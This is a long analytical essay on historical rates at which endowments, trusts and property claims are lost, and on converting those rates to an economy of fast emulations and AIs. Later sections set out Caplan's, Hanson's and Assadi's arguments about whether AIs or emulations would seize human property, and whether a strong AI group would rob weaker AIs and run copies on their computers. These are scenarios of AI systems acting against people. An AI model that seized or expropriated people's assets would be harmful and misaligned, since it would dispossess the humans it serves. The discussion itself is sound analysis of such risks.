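All this assumes that the copies fail independently. If a single event with a 0.5% yearly chance can destroy all the copies, the yearly risk of losing everything can't fall below 0.5%, however many the founder makes. Five waqfs in one Ottoman city would have protected a founder from a dishonest manager, but the law of 1954 would still have moved all their capital into the same bank.

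### Trammell's other two objections

Trammell also suggested that many failed endowments were never meant to last for ever. Gwern's answer is convincing for waqfs, which had to be permanent to be valid, and for monasteries that had promised to pray for a donor until the end of time. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, Trammell suggested more modestly that founders wanted their institutions to last, but that few seem to have thought hard about how one would survive a thousand years.

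They also disagreed about whether large funds are in more danger than small ones. Gwern argued that great fortunes attract predators, citing the English Church and the armed Buddhist monasteries of Japan. Trammell pointed out that mobs and governments have attacked poor people as well. The cases suggest that small and large funds face different risks. Most of the Kent charities that disappeared were small, while Parliament acted against plans like Thellusson's because such a fund might grow so large.

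### Correcting for endowments that left no trace

Survivorship bias makes the calculated rate of loss too low, which is a different problem from correlated loss, which makes historians too confident in whatever rate they calculate. We can still put limits on the size of the error from survivorship bias without records of the missing cases.

Suppose that historians can trace a share q of the original capital, and that a share s of the traced capital survived. If all the untraced capital was lost, the surviving share of the whole is qs. If all of it survived, the share is qs + 1 − q. The rate of loss over t years therefore lies between

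−ln(qs + 1 − q)/t and −ln(qs)/t

In Kent, the 436 trusts that Jordan could trace held 41% of the endowed capital, and 97.1% of what they held survived. Over 250 years, the rate of loss was therefore between 0.005% a year, if all the untraced capital survived, and 0.37%, if none did. The true rate is probably well above the minimum, since trusts that survived were easier to trace. But even the maximum is less than a quarter of the rate in Bursa. The comparison isn't exact, because the Kent rate is for capital and the Bursa rate is for the number of funds, and small funds failed more often.

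The Bursa registers need less correction of this kind. Clerks listed waqfs while they were still running, so a fund that later failed was about as likely to appear as one that lasted.

Gwern applied the same idea to shares. The long-run return of 7% a year that investors used to quote came from countries whose markets had survived. Gwern thought that a fair average for the 20th century, including places such as tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, might be closer to 2%. Total losses alone could hardly explain so large a gap, since losing 2 of 23 national markets over 118 years would lower the average return by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The rest would have to come from markets that survived but did very badly.

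### Dickens's estimate

In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens also used those two wiped-out markets as the basis for an estimate of the philanthropic discount rate. This is the yearly rate at which donors should place less value on future spending because their money may by then be gone, useless or in the wrong hands. In the simplest version of his model, donors should spend that share of their fund each year. A donor who believes the rate is 0.5% would spend far less than the 5% that American law requires of most foundations.

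Dickens treated expropriation separately from value drift, his term for purpose drift, which includes donors losing interest in their own cause.

| Term | Dickens's yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Expropriation | 0–0.05% |
| Value drift in institutions | 0.5% |
| Value drift in individual donors | 10% |

Dickens took the figure for expropriation from a yearbook of investment returns by Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton. Between 1900 and 2018, investors in 2 of its 23 countries, Russia and China, lost everything in communist revolutions. That is 0.07% a year if every country counts equally, or 0.05% if larger markets count for more. Both countries were poor at the time, so he thought the risk in rich countries was lower.

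Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were independent, they would be consistent with true rates from about 0.01% to 0.27% a year. The yearbook also leaves out Cuba and other small markets, which matter little to an investor diversified across the world but a great deal to the people who live there. It also records only what happened to shareholders. Land reforms that took property for less than its value occurred in a given country at a rate of about 0.4–0.5% a year, and most of them did not affect the stock market.

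Dickens deliberately excluded partial losses, such as the American government's forced purchase of gold in the 1930s. A commenter objected that two chances of losing half your assets are about as bad as one chance of losing them all. Dickens replied that good returns can make up for a partial loss, but a total loss leaves nothing to invest. The exclusion is reasonable in his model, which treats partial losses as a lower investment return, but it means that his 0.05% is not comparable with a count of seizures that includes partial ones.

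The 0.5% for institutions is less solid than it looks as a separate line in a table. Dickens found no study that measured purpose drift on its own, so he used two figures for institutions ending in any way. One came from Trammell, who took what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years. For those that aimed to last and had clear values, he very tentatively put the combined rate of drift and expropriation at 0.5% a year. The other was futurist Anders Sandberg's estimate that nations have a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year.

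Trammell's figure already includes expropriation, so adding a separate term for it counts that risk twice, though the effect is small. The match between Trammell's figure and Sandberg's does not strongly confirm either, since one concerns foundations and the other countries.

Dickens added terms for human extinction and for AI that might make money worthless, and gave a total of 0.5–2.3% a year for institutions. But the upper ends of the ranges in his summary add up to about 3.75%, mostly because of AI. He called all the figures rough guesses and argued that better ones would be worth a lot to donors.

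### Whether states die at a constant rate

If the risk of ending never changes, a rate of 0.5% a year means an average life of 1/0.005, or 200 years. That is also the average for 324 states that existed before 1800, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). But the risk may not be constant. *The vulnerability of aging states*, from the same research led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off.

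Earlier work had found no such ageing. In 2011 Samuel Arbesman studied about forty empires and concluded that their lifetimes fitted a constant risk. *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats* reports that Sandberg reached the same result with several other datasets. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, also found a constant risk for farming civilisations. Scheffer's team studied hundreds of states, so it may have detected a pattern that forty empires were too few to show. Researchers also disagree about when a state begins and ends. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, which covers more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021, may help settle this.

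The disagreement matters to anyone using the 0.5%. If a state's risk rises in a straight line from zero for 200 years and then stays constant, and the average life is still 200 years, the risk reaches about 0.9% a year. An endowment in an old state would then face nearly twice the risk that the average suggests, and one in a new state would face much less.

The end of a state is a poor proxy for the loss of property. England's bishoprics kept most of their land through the Norman Conquest, and Egypt's waqfs survived the Ottoman conquest, but the English monasteries lost everything under a dynasty that lasted another 60 years. A commenter on Dickens's post also pointed out that some institutions last only by changing what they stand for. The Catholic Church has existed continuously since the 11th century, but it promotes quite different things today.

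### Whether 2% a year is too high

In another exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant doubted that a careful donor's risk of losing a fund to seizure, drift or anything else could be as high as 2% a year. A careful donor could write precise values into the fund's constitution, choose successors slowly and spread the money across countries and people.

Another participant replied that a rate below 2% would be lower than any group of charities had ever achieved. He was counting the share of resources that would still serve the founder's original mission after 100 years, which at 2% a year would be about 14%. He argued that religious orders with written creeds and careful succession had already tried most of the suggested safeguards, so the donor needed a different plan. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that modern donors could cut drift to about a tenth of its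 historical rate. Small donors would find it especially hard, because few dedicated people would want to run a tiny fund.

The Kent charities make his historical claim doubtful. At a loss of 2% a year, less than 1% of their capital would still have served its original purpose after 250 years. At least 40% of the capital survived, so more than 98% of what survived would have had to go to other uses. Jordan, who knew how later trustees had run these charities, described nothing on that scale. Changes in purpose were common elsewhere, but nobody has counted them for a whole group of endowments.

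A participant in the LessWrong thread offered another reason for optimism, arguing that expropriation had become much rarer, especially in advanced societies. Gwern doubted this, and another commenter expected governments to take more as they grew more powerful. The 20th century gives little support to a steady decline, since it had most of the world's land reforms and nearly all its hyperinflations. Rich democracies have been much safer since 1950, but a 1% yearly chance of a general seizure would still produce 75 years without one nearly half the time.

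### How mixed risks change the rate

All these estimates assume that a single rate can describe a group of claims. But some claims are much safer than others, so the measured rate depends on the length of the period studied.

Suppose that half of a large group of claims face a 0.2% risk of loss each year and the other half face 3%. The share that survives t years is

S = 0.5 × exp(−0.002t) + 0.5 × exp(−0.03t)

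| Years | Share surviving | Average yearly rate so far | Safer claims as a share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 1.50% | 57% |
| 100 | 43% | 0.83% | 94% |
| 500 | 18% | 0.34% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0.27% | Nearly 100% |

The rate seems to fall by more than four-fifths, although no claim becomes safer. The risky claims disappear first, so the survivors are increasingly the ones that were safe from the start. A historian who measured a loss of 0.83% a year over the first century and assumed it would continue would expect 0.02% of the claims to last 1,000 years. In fact about 7% would, nearly 300 times as many.

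It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and apply the loss rate of old claims to new ones. Someone who studied only claims that were already 500 years old would find a yearly rate of 0.2%, but a new founder's average risk in the first year is 1.6%. Old colleges and water bonds are therefore poor guides to the risk a new claim faces, even apart from the gaps in the records.

Some evidence suggests that real endowments were mixed in this way. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Trammell cited the economist Greg Mankiw's view that family trusts tend not to last. Trammell thought that foundations and religious bodies had done better, though he warned that the sample was small. A survival curve alone cannot show whether the group was mixed or whether each endowment became safer as it aged, perhaps because it gained gifts and powerful friends. A mixture of states should also make their risk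 of ending appear to fall with age, so if Scheffer's team is right that it rose, each state's own risk must have risen enough with age to outweigh that effect.

The same arithmetic applies when we are unsure about the risk to a single fund. One participant in the LessWrong thread argued that most of the expected value of a very long investment comes from the possibility that the rate of loss is low, an idea he connected with the economist Martin Weitzman. Suppose we assign a 1% chance to a yearly loss rate of 0.2% and a 99% chance to a rate of 3%. The fund then has about a 0.14% chance of lasting 1,000 years, almost all of it from the lower rate.

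Gwern dismissed this as pure theory. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how likely the low rate is. We have to guess that probability from the thinnest part of the evidence, and thousand-year forecasts are almost proportional to that guess.

Dickens expected the rate of purpose drift to fall over time for a related reason. Institutions that keep to their values and spend slowly should come to own a growing share of all endowed wealth. A commenter doubted this and compared such institutions to sharks, which have changed little over millions of years but have not taken over the world. An institution that does not adapt may outlast its old rivals but lose ground to new ones.

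### Yearly rates by kind of claim

The rates below measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The losses include both a consol that paid every instalment but lost buying power over centuries and a farm whose owner lost title in a day when a government seized it. If two risks threaten the same claim, their rates can be added unless one already includes the other. A blank means the surviving evidence does not support even a rough figure.

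| Kind of claim | Yearly rate of loss | What counts as loss | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash waqfs in Bursa, 1555–1823 | 0.9–2.6% | The fund disappears from the registers | Some funds may only have merged, and the registers end before the state took control |
| Waqfs that held land and buildings | | The waqf ends | Nobody has followed a whole group of them |
| Charities in Kent, about 1600–1860 | 0.005–0.37% | The capital no longer belongs to a charity | Survivors were easier to trace, and the upper figure assumes that all untraced capital was lost |
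| English monasteries, 1066–1536 | About 0.2% | The Crown seizes all of them | A single event, which also fits rates from 0.005% to 0.8% |
| Farmland in Latin America, 1930–2008 | About 0.26% | The state takes the land and redistributes it | Official totals may include land the state already owned |
| Catholic-owned land in Ireland, 1641–1703 | 2.3% | The land leaves Catholic hands | The period is known for its wars and confiscations |
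| Foreign government bonds since 1815 | About 0.9% | Lenders lose capital in a default | Losses came in waves, and the rate leaves out inflation |
| British consols, 1750s–2015 | 2.1% | The interest loses buying power | One country that never missed a payment, with most of the loss after 1914 |
| National stock markets, 1900–2018 | 0.05–0.07% | Investors in a whole country lose everything | Leaves out partial losses and small countries |
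| Family wealth in Florence, 1427–2011 | 0.6–0.7% | The gap between rich and poor surnames closes | Errors in matching families make the rate too high |
| Oxford and Cambridge colleges | | The college closes | The best financial records come from rich survivors |
| Perpetual family trusts in the United States | | The trust ends early or runs out of money | Nearly all are less than 40 years old |
| Endowments of any kind, purpose drift only | | The money goes to a use the founder did not intend | Existing estimates combine drift with closure and seizure |

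## Converting historical risk to the time of fast minds

All the yearly rates in that table come from societies in which everybody thought at about the same speed, so a calendar year was also a year of experience for both the rulers who might seize property and the owners who might lose it. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a person experiences a year in 8.8 hours. For such minds, a risk of 1% a year could mean 1% per calendar year or 1% per year of experience.

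### Hanson's scenario

Hanson imagines that the first cheap human-level AI comes from scanning human brains and running copies of them, called emulations, on computers. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says an emulation's useful career lasts perhaps a subjective century, after which its mind is too inflexible to compete with younger ones and it retires to a slower speed. At the typical speed of 1,000 times human, that century takes about five weeks.

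Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. One of his arguments, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, is that today's factories could turn out a mass of machines like their own in one to three months. An emulation economy could make new workers as fast as it makes machines, so labour shortages would no longer limit growth. Hanson also extrapolates from the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. He doesn't think faster thinking alone would add much to growth, so thinking speed and economic growth could rise by very different amounts.

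Humans cannot earn wages in this economy, so they live on their capital. As a group they own everything at the start, and Hanson expects their total wealth to rise quickly while their share of all wealth falls. The era lasts a year or two, and he says he doesn't know what comes next.

Caplan thinks monthly doubling is absurd and puts its odds at one in a million even if emulations arrive. He argues that zoning, scarce resources and slow human workers would get in the way, and that faster growth would meet more such obstacles. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming and industry, and that those obstacles eventually gave way.

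### Caplan's objection

Caplan's argument about property accepts the scenario for the sake of argument. On Econlib (2016), he pointed out that emulations live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of them has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year is around 40%. He did not show his working, but the sum is presumably

P = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

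where n is the number of generations in a calendar year. The answer depends on how fast the emulations run and on how long a generation lasts.

| Subjective years in a calendar year | Length of a generation | Generations | Chance of expropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 years | 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100 years, the length of Hanson's careers | 10 | 5% |

The risk therefore reaches Caplan's 40% only after about 100 generations, which requires a speed well above what Hanson considers typical. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years per generation, the risk is 18% in the first year and 33% over two years.

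In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the book was less reassuring than Caplan had taken it to be. He had called a comfortable human retirement "a reasonable hope", which was far from telling people not to worry. He said he could offer few guarantees and say little about what would follow the first year or two.

"Never mind 'guarantees'," Caplan replied on Econlib. His argument implied that people would probably be wiped out about a year into the era, and he asked Hanson whether it was wrong and, if so, why. In a short summary of his views on Econlib, he also wrote that he expected the risk to grow over time because emulations would come to see themselves as a separate group.

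Hanson had already conceded part of the point in his book. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) quotes his warning that human assets may be safe only while the emulations' civilisation is stable. He found it hard to offer much assurance of that over tens of thousands of subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, this is tens of calendar years, so Hanson was worried about a human lifetime rather than the first year, as Caplan was. Neither explained why the risk should build up with each generation of emulations, though any estimate of the risk depends almost entirely on whether it does.

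### How much the unit matters

A risk of 0.5% per 25-year generation is about 0.02% a year, lower than nearly every historical rate in the table above. If the risk is instead 0.5% per subjective year, the chance of loss in one calendar year at 1,000 times speed is 1 − exp(−5), or 99.3%. The cash waqfs of Bursa had a half-life of 42 years. If their risk had followed subjective time at that speed, half would have disappeared in about 15 calendar days.

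Subjective years are only one possible clock, meaning a unit of time or change with which risk builds up. If h is the rate of loss per unit and N is the number of units in a calendar year, the chance of loss in that year is

P = 1 − exp(−hN)

The table shows how a farm's 0.5% yearly risk of expropriation changes under four different clocks in Hanson's scenario. That risk is close to the rate at which countries began redistributing land in the 20th century.

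| Clock | Chance of loss per unit | Units in one calendar year | Chance of losing the farm that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective years | 0.5% | 1,000 | 99% |
| Calendar years | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Economic doublings | 11% | 12 | 76% |
| Political upheavals | 10% | 1 to 50 | 10% to 99% |

### Subjective years

Anyone who wants to seize property has to make plans, find allies and win arguments, and fast minds could do all of this sooner. Finnveden and colleagues argue that wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and new technology, and that faster thinking would speed up both. If such events sped up in proportion to thinking speed, people would live through a lot of turmoil in a year.

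But in the past, slow thinking rarely delayed seizures. Lenin's government needed a day to abolish landlords' ownership, and Henry VIII needed about four years to close the monasteries. Seizures were far apart mostly because the events that led to them, such as a war, a debt crisis or a quarrel with the Pope, were far apart. Subjective years are the right unit only if fast minds also cause such crises 1,000 times as often.

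No past society thought much faster than another, so the closest thing to a historical test is faster communication. In the 1820s, news from Rio de Janeiro took about two months to reach London by sailing ship. After a telegraph cable reached Brazil in 1874, news took a day or less. Yet the great waves of government default kept coming fifty or sixty years apart, in the 1820s, 1870s, 1930s and 1980s.

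Individual defaults may have become more common, since the rough estimates given earlier put the yearly chance at 1.1% before 1870 and 2.7% since 1970. The default rate therefore rose by two and a half times at most, while news came to travel about sixty times faster. If faster thinking had an equally weak effect, a thousandfold speed-up would raise the farm's risk four or five times, to a little over 2% a year. One comparison is a weak basis for extrapolation, but it gives no support to a risk of 99%.

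The printing press is better evidence for a link. Finnveden and colleagues cite research finding that the press played a significant role in the spread of Protestantism, and Protestant rulers across northern Europe went on to seize church land. But printing seems to have helped cause one great wave of seizures, and the rate of seizure did not rise permanently.

### Calendar years

Some dangers do not depend on how fast anyone thinks. Earthquakes and fires, which destroyed waqf buildings, would be no more frequent in a city of fast minds. Human lifetimes and harvests also run on calendar time, as do elections if people are still the voters. For a farm that faced only such dangers, the risk would stay at 0.5% in the first year and 1% over a two-year era.

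The steady spacing of the default waves fits this clock well. But the borrowers and lenders all lived through one subjective year per calendar year, so the same dates fit subjective years too. We therefore can't use historical rates of loss, however precise, to choose between the two clocks.

Someone who thinks these two clocks are equally likely to be right should give the farm a 50% chance of staying with its owner for one year and a 48% chance for ten. As in the earlier example of claims with mixed risks, nearly all the long-run survival comes from the case with the low rate. If the owner still held the farm after one year, the odds in favour of calendar years would rise from even to about 150 to 1.

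### Economic doublings

Growth creates new wealth, and the owners of that wealth may have little reason to respect old claims. Growth also affects public finance, and governments were short of money in nearly every mass seizure. In an economy that doubled every month, interest rates would probably be so high that a debt could become unpayable within weeks.

By Angus Maddison's estimates, world output doubled about once between 1000 and 1500, three times between 1500 and 1900, and a little over four times in the 20th century, or about once every 24 years. At a 0.5% annual risk of loss, the farm had an 11% chance of being lost during each 24-year doubling. If output doubled twelve times in a year and the risk per doubling stayed the same, the chance of losing the farm that year would be 76%.

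This result is sensitive to the growth rates before and after the transition. Hanson puts the economy's current doubling time at fifteen years, which would lower the risk to 59%. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects the economy to double "every few months or faster" after the next great transition. With the 20th-century figure and a doubling every three months, the risk is 38%. Caplan said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. If they did exactly that, the farm's risk would be 1% a year, so if risk scales with economic growth, his doubts about growth weaken his own warning.

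If seizures kept pace with economic growth, they should have become far more frequent. Output doubled five to six times as often in the 20th century as in the four centuries before it. Almost every country in western Europe took most of its monasteries' land at least once between 1500 and 1900, a rate of at least 0.25% a year. In the 20th century, countries began redistributing private land at a rate of about 0.4% a year. This increase is much smaller than the increase in growth, though the comparison is rough because it sets church land in Europe against private land across the world.

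The fastest-growing countries were not the most dangerous for owners either. Taiwan's economy doubled roughly every eight or nine years for several decades after its land reform of 1953, without another general redistribution of farmland. The default waves also did not come closer together when world output grew faster. The gap between the first and second waves was about as long as the gap between the third and fourth, though world output doubled less than once in the earlier gap and about two and a half times in the later one.

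The 20th-century hyperinflations fit better, though the end of metal-backed money explains them more directly than growth does. Individual defaults may fit too. Their rate may have risen two and a half times between the period before 1870 and the period since 1970, while the pace of growth roughly tripled.

Doublings of output are by definition the right unit of time for dilution, because the owners' share depends on total growth. Twelve doublings multiply output by 4,096. If people started with everything and lost to others or spent a tenth of the gains on their capital, they would hold 44% of all wealth at the end of the year and be nearly 1,800 times richer. If they lost or spent half the gains, they would hold 1.6% and still be 64 times richer. In Britain, a decline in landowners' share on that scale took more than a century.

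### Upheavals and changes of ruler

Governments seldom took property on a large scale in quiet times. Nearly all total repudiations of foreign debt, for example, followed a revolution or a similar political break. If the danger to property comes from upheavals, we should measure risk by counting upheavals rather than years.

Routine changes of ruler are a poor guide to the risk of seizure. England had twenty monarchs from William the Conqueror to Henry VIII, and only the last seized the monasteries. Britain has had nearly sixty prime ministers since 1721, who changed about four times as often as those monarchs, and none ordered a general seizure of land.

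Violent political changes don't reliably predict seizures either. Between 1399 and 1485 English kings lost the throne by force six times, and the monasteries kept their land every time. Henry VIII, who seized that land, had inherited the crown peacefully. French bondholders also kept receiving interest through several changes of regime in the 19th century. An upheaval seems to raise the risk, but most owners keep their property through most upheavals.

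Suppose the farm's country has an upheaval every twenty years, and the owner has a 10% chance of losing the farm in each. The risk is still 0.5% a year, as before. To convert it, we need to know how many upheavals fast minds would have in a calendar year, which we can't learn from history. If upheavals sped up as much as thinking did, there would be fifty a year, and the owner would almost certainly lose the farm within the year.

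Hanson's forecast implies at least one upheaval, since something has to end the era after a year or two. A single upheaval would put the risk at 10%. He thinks war would be more likely because emulations would be poor, but less likely because they would be old in subjective years. He also expects their huge cities to lead to fewer small wars and more big ones.

### Minds that do not age

Hanson's emulations become inflexible and are replaced by others, but Finnveden and colleagues consider AI systems that need never age or die. Without generations, n in Caplan's formula is zero and so is the risk, which is wrong because rulers lose power for many reasons besides death.

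Finnveden and colleagues report Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. They also cite Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both could be true, since few dictators die in office, but the deaths of Stalin and Mao led to large changes.

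A ruler's death could also help owners. Bayezid II returned the waqf lands that his father had seized, and China's Buddhist monasteries began to rebuild after Emperor Wuzong died. If rulers never died, owners would face fewer dangerous successions, but those who had already lost their property might never get it back.

### Slow courts and slow factories

Much of the world would not speed up a thousandfold. Hanson notes that a trip across a city would seem very slow to a fast mind, and his growth estimate depends on how long factories take to copy themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI development, where some software changes can be quick but testing, standards and changes to institutions take longer.

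Taking over a farm or a mine means moving people and machines, which limits how quickly it can be done. Ownership of a bond or a share may be recorded only in a digital register, which someone could change in an instant. Land would therefore be somewhat safer than securities from a sudden seizure by fast minds.

However, slow steps protect possession better than title. The French Church lost title to its land in a single vote in 1789, more than a year before any buyer took possession.

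Slow courts can hurt owners as well. If a human judge takes sixty days to hear a complaint, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed has had 164 subjective years to sell the asset and use the proceeds. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* notes that a slow response does not prove that existing safeguards are inadequate, because restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. For example, a register that refused unauthorised transfers would protect an owner much better than a right to sue afterwards.

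### A population at mixed speeds

Hanson expects speeds to fall into clumps, each about eight times faster than the next, with separate city districts for different speeds. The clumps below the typical 1,000 times human speed would run at about 125, 16 and 2 times human speed. If risk builds up with the minds' subjective time, the farm's yearly risk depends heavily on which clump's speed applies.

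| Speed of the minds that set the pace | Chance of losing the farm in one calendar year |
|---|---|
| 2 times human | 1% |
| 16 times human | 8% |
| 125 times human | 46% |
| 1,000 times human | 99% |

Using an average speed to convert historical risk would be misleading, because a seizure needs only one group strong enough to carry it out. If the fastest minds control the police or the registers, their speed is the relevant one. If a seizure needs the consent of slower minds, as under a constitution that gives them a veto, the relevant speed is that of the slowest group whose consent is required. Votes weighted by speed, which Hanson considers feasible, would give the fast districts most of the power.

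Slow emulations would face the same danger as humans who live on investment income. The review on Slate Star Codex describes an emulation with $10 in savings in a world where a year at normal speed costs $100. At a thousandth of human speed, it can live forever on 1% interest, but it experiences only about a week every twenty calendar years. If the fast minds around it lose property at 0.5% per subjective year, its savings have a half-life of about 51 days, which it would experience as little more than an hour.

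### How fast AI systems work today

Current AI systems are far from a thousandfold speed-up on whole tasks. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that they are typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR explains that agents take fewer steps, partly because they can often write a program in one go. If we read "several" as five and use subjective years, the farm's risk would rise from 0.5% to 2.5% a year.

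Companies can also run many copies of a system at once, which is different from running one copy faster. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could divide them up. 1,000 copies can do 1,000 years of work in a calendar year, but each copy lives through only one year. The world's population grew about tenfold between 1700 and 2000, so people did about ten times as much thinking per calendar year, but nothing in the record suggests that owners in a given country faced ten times the risk.

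AI agents are still slower than people at some tasks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 frontier models on games and web tasks that kept changing while the models were thinking. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72% of the time, against 32% for the best agent. On web tasks such as bidding in a live auction, where absorbing detailed instructions quickly helped, the best agent succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%.

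## Whether the historical record carries over to human owners among fast minds

Even if we knew which clock to use, the historical rates might not apply, because they come from societies in which both the owners and the people who took their property were human. In an economy of fast minds, beings of another kind would do nearly all the work, and they might have stronger or weaker reasons than past rulers to leave human property alone.

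### Shared laws and markets

Hanson's main reason for hope is that emulations may be reluctant to rob humans if they rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely connected ones, and if they keep many social ties to humans, as he writes in a passage that Econlib quotes. Under a shared legal system, the courts that cancelled human titles would also enforce the emulations' own contracts.

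Retired emulations might be allies for human owners, because a law against idle owners could apply to both. An emulation that starts work at 1,000 times human speed is only about five weeks from retirement. Hanson told MIT IDE that retired emulations and humans will both care greatly about what follows the emulation era. Caplan doubts that humans would be safe for long, but he objected on Econlib to Hanson's calling them marginalised. He asked readers to imagine that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets.

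History supports Hanson only in part. A shared legal system has seldom prevented a seizure, because a legislature can single out one group of owners. The French Assembly declared property an "inviolable and sacred" right in August 1789 and took the Church's land less than ten weeks later. Supporters of the seizure argued that the Church had never truly owned the land and only held it for the nation's benefit. Shared finance even made the seizure more attractive, since the state's creditors stood to be paid from the sale of the land.

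Social and political ties have a better record of protecting property. Egypt's waqfs survived the Ottoman conquest because the new rulers needed the people the waqfs supported. Human owners could count on similar protection only if the fast minds needed something from them.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi argues that AIs could have reason to respect human property even if no one needed humans. He proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages and own property, which would give them a stake in the legal system. If some of them robbed humans, every other AI would wonder whether it might be robbed next. Fewer would work or invest, leaving less to buy with the stolen wealth.

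He does not assume that AIs would share human feelings about property, and he doubts those feelings are innate. Hunter-gatherers typically force a good hunter to share his kill, and may murder one who persistently refuses. On his account, large societies respect property because it helps strangers coordinate, and AIs would have the same reason to respect it.

Salib and Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They expect AIs and humans with conflicting goals to end up in strategic competition. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi explains that in their version AIs hire humans, for example to maintain data centres, while in his own humans could live entirely off income from their property.

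His main example is Alaska, where he estimates that all non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks they hold back mostly because seizing all of that property would destroy trust in property everywhere.

The arithmetic supports him in this case. Divided among some 340 million other Americans, the seized wealth would come to about $3,000 each. American households own around $180 trillion, so the others would end up worse off if the seizure lowered the value of their own property by more than about 0.6%.

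The same calculation is less comforting for human owners in general. If humans own a share s of all wealth and AIs own the rest, seizing it stops paying when the AIs' own property loses a fraction

d = s / (1 − s)

of its value. The table ignores the cost of a fight and assumes that the AIs share the proceeds in proportion to what they already own.

| Human share of all wealth | Loss on AIs' own property that would cancel the gain |
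|---|---|
| 90% | No loss is large enough |
| 44% | 79% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1.6% | 1.6% |

After a year of monthly doublings, humans would be left with a 44% share if they lose or spend a tenth of their gains, and 1.6% if they lose or spend half. As their share shrinks, their property becomes safer in one respect, because it is a smaller prize. The AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next would protect humans least at the start, when humans own nearly everything, though the AIs might then be too weak to take it.

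How much a future loss deters an AI from seizing human property also depends on how heavily the AI discounts the future. Suppose a seizure raises the AI's annual risk of losing its own property by 0.5 percentage points. If it discounts future income at 5% a year, its property loses about 9% of its value (0.5/5.5). That would be enough to protect a human share of 1.6%, but not quite one of 10%. In an economy that doubles every month, returns and discount rates would be far higher. The same added risk would then lower the property's value by only 0.06%, and protecting even the 1.6% share would require an added risk of about 14 percentage points a year.

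### War Communism

Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921 as evidence that seizures ruin economies. In those years the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took grain from peasants, banned private trade and began trying to abolish money. He says on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60% of their people. Policy was not the only cause, since a civil war was also going on, but Lenin himself concluded that the system had failed.

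Lenin's retreat in 1921 matters more to rentiers than the economic collapse before it. The government let peasants sell what they had left after tax and legalised small private businesses. Output was back near its pre-war level by about 1927, but the landlords and foreign bondholders had recovered nothing. The economy needed peasants and workshop owners to have secure property, but it recovered without restoring what the rentiers had lost. Japan and Taiwan also grew quickly after taking land from landlords.

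War Communism is good evidence that AIs would want secure property for themselves, but weak evidence that they would extend it to humans who did no work.

### Owners who produce nothing

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, made this objection in general terms. He argued that AIs could draw an obvious line between those who do something useful and those who do not, and that a useful AI would have no reason to worry when the others lost their property.

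Assadi replied that useful AIs will not stay useful. If there are three generations of AI, with the weakest just above humans in ability, better models will one day make it obsolete. It will then own savings and do no work, like the humans. A rule that idle owners may lose everything would therefore be dangerous for anyone who expects to be idle later.

This works only if AIs expect to become obsolete and care what happens to them afterwards. Filan pointed out that AIs may be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they could keep working indefinitely. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire, but he put little weight on this. The two agreed that a company building an AI to work would prefer one that didn't want to retire.

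They then considered a group of AIs that never becomes obsolete and does 60% of the work, while weaker AIs do the other 40% and humans do none. If the strong group robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answered that the strong group could rob them as well and run more copies of itself on their computers, which conquerors of land could never do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their computers first. An economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the strong group would gain little by eliminating them.

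Several seizures did spread from one group of owners to the next, as Assadi's argument assumes.

| Country | Who lost property first | Who lost it later |
|---|---|---|
| England | Smaller monasteries, 1536 | Larger monasteries by 1540, chantries from 1547 |
| France | The Church, 1789 | Nobles who had fled abroad, from 1792; owners of government bonds, 1797 |
| Russia | Landlords, 1917 | Bondholders, 1918; peasants, through collectivisation, from 1929 |
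| China | Landlords, 1950–52 | Peasants, 1955–56 |

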